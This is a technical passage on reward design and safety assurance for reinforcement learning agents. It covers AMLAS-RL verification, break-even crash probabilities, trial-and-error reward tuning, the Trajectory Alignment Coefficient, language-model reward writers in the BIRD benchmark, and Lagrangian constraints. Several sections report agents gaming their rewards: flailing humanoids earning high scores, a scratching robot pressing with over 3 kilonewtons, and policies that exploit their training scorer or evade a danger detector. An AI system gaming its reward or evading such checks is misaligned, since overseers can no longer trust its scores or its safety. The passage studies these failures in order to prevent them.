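In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) combined random tests, targeted tests and model checking. Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts an existing procedure for arguing that a machine-learning system is safe enough to use. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, planning of training and tests, training, verification and deployment.

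They demonstrated it on a simulated vehicle with two independently driven wheels. The vehicle must carry goods to a destination while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. It senses its surroundings through 48 range readings and starts with 250 units of energy, which run down at a constant rate. It has three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** It reaches the destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
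- **SR2:** It spends no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
- **SR3:** It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers trained it for 500 episodes and tested it in 1,000 random trials. The results appeared to meet all three requirements, so the developers passed the vehicle to a separate verification team, whose test plan they had not seen.

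The verification team ran 500 random trials and 250 targeted trials in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities for a model checker.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | General verification | Targeted verification | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
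| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

In the targeted trials, the vehicle failed SR1 and SR2. Imrie and colleagues advise the team to return to the third stage and reconsider the training plan, the developers' tests and the verification plan. They don't single out the reward, which the team designs in the fourth stage. Their advice makes sense if the vehicle had too little practice near the obstacle, which could have happened because its training episodes placed everything at random.

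Neither of the results near 60% shows whether the true rate is above or below 60%, because both 95% confidence intervals include that value. The interval runs from about 51% to 64% for the targeted success rate and from about 56% to 65% for the general rate.

The team also compared SR2's limit with the average time in unsafe zones, although SR2 applies to each mission. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on three quarters of its missions and 47 on the rest, the average would be 15.5, and a quarter of its missions would break the limit.

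The printed formulas for the model checker swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so read literally they require a collision probability of at least 0.6. The reported results fit the intended requirements, but a model checker evaluates whatever formula it receives, so somebody also has to check that the formula expresses the intended requirement.

### How much crash risk a reward function accepts

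All these methods need a trained policy. Knox and colleagues instead test the reward function itself by finding the crash probability at which it ranks driving and staying parked equally. They then compare this probability with the risks people accept on the road.

Let S be the return for a successful drive, I the return for staying idle and K the return for a crash. A car that crashes with probability q has an expected return of (1 − q)S + qK. Setting this equal to I gives

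q = (S − I) / (S − K)

If the car crashes less often than this, the reward ranks driving above staying parked.

The most cautious reward they tested came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving among pedestrians. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 0.1 for each change of speed. A collision at v metres per second costs 1000 × (v² + 0.5). For a typical 40-metre trip, a successful drive scores −31.4, waiting until a 120-second limit scores −120, and crashing halfway scores −2,342. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the break-even figure there matches −2,342, which is also what the reward formula gives.) The break-even crash probability is therefore

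q = (−31.4 + 120) / (−31.4 + 2,342) ≈ 0.038

This reward favours driving even if the car crashes on one trip in 26, or about once every 1.02 kilometres. Another reward, for crossing road junctions, breaks even at a collision probability of 0.165, or one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. The crash rate acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward is about 2,000 times this driver's estimated rate of roughly one collision every 2,000 kilometres.

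The other seven of the nine rewards have no break-even point, because crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. Under the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, for instance, a one-kilometre drive scores 1,003, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. Total damage to the car subtracts only 0.00002 from the score. One of the seven was for a racing video game, so real crash rates are a poor standard for judging it.

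The exact break-even points depend on assumptions about the trip. LeTS-Drive doesn't end a run after 120 seconds, but Knox and colleagues assumed the idle car's run ended at that limit. If the car had waited only 60 seconds, q would have been about 0.012 instead of 0.038. The other assumptions would have to be off by a factor of thousands to bring the reward close to human standards.

The same formula can be used to calculate the penalty needed for a given risk limit. For LeTS-Drive, a crash would have to score about −8,900 to make a 1% crash probability the break-even point, and about −4.4 million to match the drunk teenager's crash risk. A penalty that large could teach a partly trained agent never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or adjusting the penalty during training.

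### What a mismatch can mean

Consider again the delivery robot that can follow a Slow, Medium or Fast policy. Suppose tests put its crash probability at 0.04 a day, above the limit of 0.01, because it is using Fast. Medium would meet the limit, but with 14 deliveries a day instead of 18. The mismatch has several possible explanations, which the designer should consider before raising the crash penalty.

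**The risk model may be wrong.** If simulated pedestrians never step aside, the robot may crash less often in the real building than in the tests. A larger penalty would then reduce deliveries unnecessarily. A risk model can also miss a real danger. When He and colleagues moved their policy from simulation to a physical robot in a similar arena, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. If the limit had been 5%, the simulation would not have revealed that the physical robot would exceed it. The researchers attribute the robot's lower success rate to difficulties of physical deployment, including sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands.

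Their second safety check didn't reveal the problem either. It calculated which actions the policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then simulated a sample of those actions over the next short interval. The check passed 99.1% of states in simulation and 99.2% on the real robot. A sensible first step is therefore to compare predicted violations with those in a modest number of real or more realistic runs, provided the runs are safe.

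**The limit may be unattainable.** To find out, the designer can train an agent to minimise risk while making some minimum number of deliveries. Without that minimum, the agent could stay parked. If the limit were 0.0005, none of the three delivery policies would meet it, and no crash penalty could produce a working robot that did. The designer would need better brakes, an easier route or a different limit. Failing to find a policy that meets the limit doesn't prove that none exists, since the training may have missed a safer one. If the model is small enough, a model checker can calculate the lowest possible risk, which shows whether the limit is attainable in that model.

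**The weights or target may be wrong.** If some policy stays within the limit, the designer can use the training reward to compare its average return with the trained policy's. The comparison needs averages because a single run without a crash would make the Fast policy look harmless. Suppose the robot's penalty is the squared difference between its deliveries and a target of 18, plus 100 times its crash probability. Fast scores −4 and Medium −16.5, so the policy that breaks the limit earns the higher return.

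Raising the weight to 500 or lowering the target to 14 would put Medium first, and the lower target leaves more room for error in the crash estimates. If every policy within the limit falls well short of the target, the target is probably too high.

**Training may be unfinished.** If the weight is already 500 and the robot still chooses Fast, it is earning less reward than it could. The designer can train it for longer, start again from different random settings or change the algorithm. Raising the penalty further may make the problem worse. In Mestres and colleagues' drone experiment, standard training with safety penalties still produced frequent violations, and larger penalties made training unstable. In their experiment with a squatting humanoid robot, however, a well-chosen penalty made standard training about as safe as their own method.

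The team working on the AMLAS-RL vehicle could make the same comparison by scoring its usual route and a safer route around the unsafe zones, both starting near the obstacle. If the safer route has the higher expected return, more training from starts near the obstacle could help. If it has the lower return, the penalty of 0.1 per step is probably too small, and a better training plan alone won't fix the problem.

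### Meeting the limits without doing the task

A low computed risk shows only that the agent avoids the harms that the designer chose to measure. A robot that stays parked avoids collisions but delivers nothing. The traffic agent that stopped its cars on the motorway's on-ramps could also have met a strict limit on collisions while making everyone's commute longer.

Adding a performance requirement such as SR1 rules out doing nothing, but it can't rule out every unwanted behaviour. Imrie and colleagues imagine that their vehicle learns to make every trip in reverse. It could reach its destination, avoid the obstacle and stay out of the unsafe zones, yet damage the goods by the way it carries them. None of the three requirements restricts the direction of travel.

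The designer therefore has to measure success and safety separately. Wan and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks that do this, robot policies that complete more tasks are not safer. They also warn that a robot can meet a final-state test exactly and still fail the task.

They suggest checking whether an improvement is real by scoring the policy with programs that were not used in its training. Suppose the score from the program used in training rises from 0.40 to 0.90, while the average score from a separate panel of programs rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's scores. If the panel's average falls instead, the policy may be exploiting the program that trained it.

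If an agent loses reward whenever a program predicts danger, it can learn to avoid danger, or it can learn to reach dangerous situations that the program does not detect. Both lower the computed risk. The designer can distinguish them by keeping a second risk measure out of training and examining the runs where the two measures differ.

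## Revising the reward between training runs

A designer who traces a mismatch to the weights or the target usually changes the numbers, trains a new agent and measures its behaviour again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) calls this loop iterative reward design (IRD). (IRD also stands for inverse reward design, which infers the true objective from the reward a designer wrote.) All eight driving-research teams that answered questions from Knox and colleagues ran the loop by trial and error.

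Each round normally requires a full training run, and the designer may learn very little from it. For example, the delivery robot's designer could double the crash weight twice without changing which policy is best.

### Experts revising by hand

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people work through this loop for an hour each. Most were graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the last step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry.

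Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. A reward of 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added something to that reward.

The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the simple reward. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The corners changed at random between training runs and the reward was supposed to work for every placement, so 53% of the participants had misspecified a reward made up of four numbers.

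The main cause was that participants graded how good each situation was, whereas the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over 200 steps. One participant gave seemingly sensible grades of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the agent can collect 0.3 at almost every step by standing at the water and drinking. If it sets out for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back to the water. When the food is nine steps away, the agent reaches it before becoming thirsty only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water for ever. In the study, 83% of participants graded situations this way, and 30% remarked that rewards add up.

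Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm or group of settings but does worse than another reward across the rest. They retrained agents on every reward participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. They analyzed only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that led to a total score of 138,092 over training and submitted one that led to 1,031.

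This shows that a reward tuned with one algorithm may fail when a team switches to another. These 15 participants may still have chosen well for their own purposes, because the researchers replaced each participant's algorithm and settings with standard ones.

A larger experiment without participants suggests that the problem is common. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores during training. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11. Each score averaged only ten runs, so chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement. But when the researchers repeated one of the extreme cases 1,000 times, the same reward led to an average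 score between 5,000 and 20,000 with one discount factor and between 87,000 and 102,000 with the other.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. One defines the task and stays fixed, so that different agents can be compared fairly. The designer can tune the other to help the algorithm learn.

### Feedback without training: the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A designer can catch some errors before training anything, by checking whether the reward ranks behaviour as people do. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns that check into a score. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of policies whose outcomes have known probabilities. The designer then ranks the same pairs by their expected return. The coefficient is

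σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Knox's example of the car provides four behaviours to compare:

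| Behaviour | Person's ranking | Return if a crash scores −50 | Return if a crash scores −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives nine times in ten, otherwise crashes | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Crashes | 4 | −50 | −100 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. With the crash reward at −50, five pairs agree and one disagrees, because the reward ranks the risky policy above staying parked. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. With the crash reward at −100, all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1.

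If the designer forgot the crash penalty, so that a crash scored 0, crashing would tie with staying parked and the risky policy would score 9. Four pairs would then agree, one would disagree and one would tie under the reward, which gives 3 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

A perfect coefficient shows agreement only on the behaviours compared. Suppose the person adds a policy that crashes once in twenty runs and ranks it just below staying parked. With a crash at −100, that policy has an expected return of 4.5, so one of the ten pairs is now wrong and the coefficient falls to 0.8. The coefficient also counts every reversed pair equally, so it can be as high as 0.67 even when the single error is the one that would make the car drive dangerously.

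*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Adding a potential-based term also leaves it unchanged, provided the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of situations. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, so the person may not need to rank many.

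The same researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents in 65% of cases. The figure was 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient. This was an easy test of the coefficient, because the trajectories were ranked by the task's true score, without human error.

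*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners had to set eight weights for Lunar Lander from scratch. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, preferring landings on the pad, and participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn that researcher's preferences. After every change of weights, all participants saw the return of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

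The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. On average, agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs if the participant had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The lower figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one of the five participants must have chosen weights that succeeded almost every time, while the other four chose weights that almost never did.

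Even with the coefficient, participants' weights did much worse than Lunar Lander's default weights, which succeeded in every run. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. They could make so many revisions in one sitting because nobody trained an agent between them. The study therefore tests how well people can tune weights to fit a set of preferences, but not what they might have learned from watching a trained agent.

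### Fitting the weights to people's preferences

If the aim is to raise the coefficient, a program can do the tuning. The coefficient itself is awkward to optimise because it stays constant until a pair changes order and then jumps. The researchers replaced it with a smooth version, the average over all pairs of

y × tanh[α(G₁ − G₂)]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories. The label y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. Because tanh flattens at both ends, a pair that the reward ranks in the wrong order by a large margin has little influence on the next adjustment. This helps when the person made a mistake or was reacting to something that the reward's components don't measure.

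Weights fitted to the 148 Lunar Lander comparisons led to successful landings in 70% of runs. The standard method of fitting a reward to preferences reached 50%, but the difference could be due to chance. The fitted weights did about as well as those from participants who had seen the coefficient and significantly better than those from participants who hadn't.

The approach had a clearer advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers fitted the weight on progress along the track to 1,429 comparisons that favoured faster laps. The standard method lowered the weight from its default of 1 to 0.5, because the pairs it couldn't fit counteracted the others until the weight stopped changing. The new method raised the weight from 1 to 7, and the average best lap fell from 276.0 seconds to 270.7.

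The researchers also fitted weights to preferences for timid driving. The new weights removed the reward for overtaking and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The resulting agents had fewer collisions and finished further back. In both cases the program adjusted one or two weights on components people had already written, and the researchers held the rest fixed.

### Finding the situations where a reward fails

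A reward can pass every test because the tests are too similar. Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study designed rewards that worked when the food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for the next situation to show the designer.

The designer starts with weights that produce good behaviour in a few situations. Drawing on inverse reward design, the program treats these weights as evidence about the true ones. It keeps a large sample of candidates for the true weights and estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the current weights ŵ if a candidate w were correct:

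probability of ŵ given w ∝ exp[β × R_w(behaviour under ŵ)]

R_w is the total reward that the candidate assigns to the behaviour the designer accepted. The number β represents how careful the program assumes the designer is. The program then picks the new situation in which the designer's response should narrow down the candidates most.

The office robot shows why this leads to useful tests. A designer who has tested only an empty corridor can't tell a bump penalty of 2 from a penalty of 5, because the robot takes the fast route under both. With one person in the corridor, it takes the fast route if the penalty is 2 and the quiet route if it is 5. The program would propose the occupied corridor as a test, and the designer would have to decide which route the robot should take.

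He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones, using a reward with six weighted components. In tests with a simulated designer whose true weights were known, the method recovered better weights than choosing situations at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

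They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own university, who revised a reward over four rounds. In new situations, the researchers used seven checks to count violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards revised with the program's situations led to fewer violations than those revised with random or crowded ones.

Several of the situations that experts rated most troubling violated none of the seven checks. In some, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A designer who looked only for violations would have overlooked these cases, but a robustness score would have shown how small the margin was.

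The method needs a simulator that can generate realistic situations, and it has to compute the best behaviour for every candidate set of weights in every candidate situation. With 100 of each, that is 10,000 problems per round. He and Dragan could solve them quickly because their car used a planner with a built-in model of how the vehicles would move. They acknowledge that training a reinforcement learning agent for each problem would be impractical. The method also assumes that one set of weights is right in every situation, though the designer can add components to the reward along the way.

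### Searching over weights and algorithm settings together

Dierkes and colleagues automated the whole loop, including the training. Their method has two levels. The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the weighted reward. The outer level chooses the reward weights w and the algorithm's settings θ, waits for training to finish and scores the policy on the task itself. In symbols, it looks for

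the w and θ that maximise O(π), where π is the policy that training with settings θ produces under weights w

The task score O might be the time taken to land or the distance walked. Training never uses O, so the designer can choose a measure that would be too sparse to learn from.

To save computing time, the outer search tests each new configuration with a ninth of the normal training. It promotes the promising ones to a third and then to the full amount, and combines good configurations to create new ones. A search used as much computation as 80 or 133 full training runs, depending on the learning algorithm.

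Searching for reward weights and algorithm settings together makes sense because the best weights depend on the settings, as the Lunar Lander tests showed. For example, a lower discount factor makes a reward at the end of a run count less relative to the intermediate rewards, so the designer may need to rebalance them. A designer who tunes the weights under poor settings and then freezes those weights can miss a combination that works much better.

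The table gives median task scores. The first three rows come from PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and the last comes from Soft Actor-Critic.

| Task | Default values | Reward weights tuned | Algorithm tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, time to land (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Four-legged robot, distance walked | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, distance walked | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
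| Table wiping, score out of 142 | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Tuning only the reward weights made little difference in most of these tests, and in two of them the median got slightly worse. But when Dierkes and colleagues trained the humanoid with Soft Actor-Critic, tuning the weights helped more than tuning the algorithm. They found no pattern that a designer could use to decide in advance which to tune. Tuning both was best or nearly best in every test, and took about as long as tuning one.

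A random search was enough to find good reward weights. When the researchers drew the weights at random but tuned the algorithm's settings as before, the wiping robot still scored 134 and the PPO humanoid 5,112.

Some good weights were far from the defaults. For Lunar Lander with PPO, the best configuration kept the algorithm's standard settings but cut the weights on distance, speed and tilt from 100 each to about 3, 1 and 0.2. The reward for landing or crashing stayed the same, so the final outcome mattered much more relative to the intermediate rewards. The median time to land fell to 207.

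A policy with a high average score can still be unreliable, so Dierkes and colleagues also ran searches with a variance penalty, setting the outer score to the average task score minus its standard deviation across runs. A policy that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30 then scores 70, while one that averages 90 with a standard deviation of 5 scores 85. For the humanoid trained with Soft Actor-Critic, the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 12% of the average to 1%, and the median score rose slightly, from 6,033 to 6,103. It didn't help the wiping robot, whose score fell from 136 to 130 while the standard deviation grew from 8% of the average to 10%.

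The variance penalty penalizes unusually good runs as well as unusually bad ones, so it doesn't replace a limit on risk. A designer with a limit on collision probability could make the outer search reject every configuration whose estimated probability exceeds it. The selected configuration would then need testing on new runs.

### Language models as reward designers

The search by Dierkes and colleagues can only adjust numbers in an existing reward formula. A language model can also write the formula itself. Given a description of the task and often the simulator's source code, it produces several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy under each, keeps the best and gives the model feedback for the next round. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the model wrote eight reward functions, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from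 0% to 89%.

Researchers have published many versions of this loop, but they used different models, tasks and amounts of training, so the results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs these versions in a common framework. The paper, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, compares six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. The same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Most searches had five rounds of eight rewards, with one policy trained on each reward, for a total of 40 policies per search.

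Five of the six methods could use a benchmark's own performance measure during the search, usually to rank the candidates. That measure was either a test of success or the reference reward, the simulator's built-in reward function, which the model writing new rewards never saw. The sixth, RDA, relied on a model to rate from video frames how fully the robot had completed the task.

REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and combines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth. Most differences among the other methods were too small to distinguish from chance. One of these methods, CARD, trained only four policies per search and did worse, but by less than expected given a training budget one-tenth the size.

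The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most reward during its training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

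Most of the other 26 had small or uncertain effects, including many that the researchers had proposed. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations and arrived at a method with five added choices. This method and a variant that ranked candidates by the benchmark's measure took the top two places overall, even when the researchers left out the tasks they had used during development.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusted their coefficients rather than their structure. If so, the model, which is expensive to run and can write any program, spends much of its time tuning weights as a designer would by hand.

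For further evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's reference reward. Their measure ignores potential-based terms and is 0 for rewards that lead to the same best policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, random rewards scored about 0.65 and the model's rewards between 0.2 and 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The policies still improved, so revision had made the rewards easier to learn from, or better suited to the algorithm, without bringing them closer to the reference. This result is compatible with coefficient tuning but doesn't establish it, since a reward's structure could change completely without changing its distance from the reference.

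The researchers also tested whether feedback between rounds helps. They gave one method, Eureka, a budget of 16 rewards and had it write them either all at once or over as many as 16 rounds. On seven of ten tasks, the number of rounds made no clear difference. On the other three, all difficult, writing every reward at once gave the worst results.

### High scores that people rejected

An outer-loop search that trains 40 policies and keeps the highest scorer can exploit flaws in the score, just as an agent can exploit flaws in its reward. To check for this, the BIRD researchers rated video clips of trained policies for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected).

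Two of the tasks required a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, 9 exceeded 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The humanoids flailed forwards. The researchers then hand-wrote two simple control programs, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable reward. The fault therefore lies in the reference reward, and any method that ranks policies by that reward will have the same fault.

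A robot's policy for scratching a patient's itch reached at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, and enough to cause severe pain.

Only two people rated the clips, and both were among the paper's authors. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. Their ratings agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). This disagreement has little effect on the verdict on the humanoids, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings for walking and crawling were the lowest possible. It is less clear how often the problem occurs elsewhere. Across all the tasks where the raters judged naturalness, 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness.

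Replacing the benchmark score with a judge that watches videos would not have solved the problem. Human raters' judgments of task completion matched the benchmark score closely for simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only loosely for the assistive robots (0.36), partly because contact force isn't visible in video. The language model judge was least accurate on the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of those policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters.

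The scratching robot's reference reward already includes terms for contact force, but the policy still scored well. A separate force limit would have flagged the policy regardless of its score.

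## Letting constraints set the weights during training

Designers can use a limit on contact force during training, as well as to flag a bad policy afterward. The training program can measure the force while the robot learns, raising the penalty for pressing too hard whenever the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it once the robot complies. The designer sets the limit, and the program searches for the penalty's weight within a single training run.

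### The constrained problem and its multipliers

In a constrained Markov decision process, let R(π) be the expected return of policy π, let C₁(π), C₂(π) and so on be its expected costs, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the limits on those costs. The task is to find the policy with the highest R(π) that satisfies

C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, …

A policy that satisfies every limit is feasible. Ordinary learning algorithms maximise a single number, so many methods fold the limits into one formula, the Lagrangian:

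L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ₁[C₁(π) − d₁] − λ₂[C₂(π) − d₂] − …

Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that can't fall below zero. The algorithm chooses the policy to maximize L and the multipliers to minimize it. If a policy breaks a limit, the matching bracket is positive, and raising its multiplier lowers L without bound. If a policy is feasible, meaning it breaks no limit, no bracket is positive, so the lowest value of L is R(π), reached when the multipliers are zero. The policy with the highest L under the least favourable multipliers is therefore the feasible policy with the highest R(π).

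In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy on the reward r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − …, a weighted sum like any other. It then measures the costs and updates each multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × [C(π) − d])

The step size η sets how strongly the multiplier reacts to a violation.

### Four rounds of updates

The delivery robot's Slow, Medium and Fast policies make 10, 14 and 18 deliveries a day, with crash probabilities of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.04. The owner's limit on the crash probability is 0.01. Suppose training finds the best of the three policies in every round, the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 2,000.

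| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Crash probability minus limit | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | +0.03 | +60 |
| 2 | 60 | Fast | +0.03 | +60 |
| 3 | 120 | Medium | −0.005 | −10 |
| 4 | 110 | Fast | +0.03 | +60 |

Two rounds of violations raise the crash weight from 0 to 120, which makes Medium the best policy. Medium crashes less often than the limit allows, so the weight then falls to 110, which makes Fast the best policy again. The next update raises the weight to 170, and Medium is best for six rounds before Fast is best again.

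The procedure never settles on Medium. Over each cycle of seven rounds, the average crash probability is (0.04 + 6 × 0.005) / 7 = 0.01, exactly the limit, and the robot averages 14.6 deliveries. A smaller step size would reduce the swings in the multiplier, but the algorithm would still choose Fast in about one round in seven, because it uses all the risk the limit permits.

The multiplier hovers around 114, the weight at which Medium and Fast score the same. It is also the rate at which deliveries increase as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 0.010 to 0.011 would allow about 0.11 more deliveries a day on average. The owner can judge whether that is worth the extra crashes.

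The multiplier rises only after the robot has broken the limit, so in the first two rounds the robot runs at four times the permitted risk. These early violations can do harm on a real robot, though not in a simulator. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee safety during training or in the policy they produce.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising. Even Slow exceeds a limit of 0.0005 by 0.0005, so the multiplier would rise by 1 in every round that Slow wins. If the robot could also park, the multiplier would eventually pass 10,000 and the robot would stop working. A multiplier that keeps rising may therefore mean that the limit is out of reach or that training hasn't found a feasible policy. A limit of exactly zero has a similar effect, because a cost that is never negative can raise the multiplier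 but can't lower it.

### Searching for weights on a grid

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how quickly the search for fixed weights gets harder as requirements are added. They worked at the games company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways while doing a task. Their agent had to cross an arena to a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running low on energy 99% of the time.

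The researchers first subtracted a fixed penalty for each kind of unwanted behaviour. They tried seven penalty sizes, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination.

With only the marker requirement, this took 7 runs. All seven agents looked at the marker often enough, and many also reached the goal reliably. Adding the lava requirement raised this to 49 runs, only two of which produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs produced an agent that met them all and did the task well.

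A grid of seven values can miss a narrow range of weights that works, so the result doesn't rule out suitable weights. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would help to some extent. The automated search by Dierkes and colleagues, for instance, spends less time on unpromising settings. But each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations, while a Lagrangian method adds only one multiplier to the same run.

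### Behaviour rates and a success requirement

Roy and colleagues then replaced the fixed penalties with constraints and made three changes to the standard method.

Roy and colleagues gave each constraint an indicator cost, which is 1 at any step where the agent shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so a limit of 0.01 on lava means at most 1% of the time. When costs have an arbitrary scale, designers may not know what limit is sensible. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who had to train an unconstrained agent first to find the range of the costs.

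The second change keeps the weights from growing without bound. The algorithm adjusts an underlying number z for each constraint and converts these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

The main reward has the value z₀ and the constraint has z₁. If the two are equal, each weight is 0.5. If z₁ is higher by 3, the constraint's weight is 0.95 and the reward's is 0.05. The researchers tested these normalised weights by training an agent under an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, and replacing it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the ordinary multiplier had grown so large that learning broke down completely. With normalised weights, training stayed stable.

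Normalisation has its own problem, because constraints that the agent hasn't yet met can leave the task with almost no weight. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, the agent learned to satisfy them all but never learned to reach the goal.

The third change, the bootstrap constraint, also requires the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short, the main reward takes the weight of this success constraint if that weight is larger than the main reward's own. The agent therefore keeps receiving reward for progress towards the goal while it learns to satisfy the other constraints. With this change, agents satisfied all five constraints and completed the task. Adding the success constraint without linking it to the main reward also worked, but more slowly.

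The comparison with the grid search isn't quite even, because the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million steps and each grid search agent trained for only 3 million. Some of the 343 failures may therefore reflect short training. But the grid search used about a billion steps in total, a hundred times as many as one constrained run, and its agents had fewer requirements to meet. The constrained method also worked in a much larger game world with buildings, uneven ground and jump pads, where an agent met four constraints after up to 50 million steps. The success requirement there was 80%.

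### Constraints without a reward

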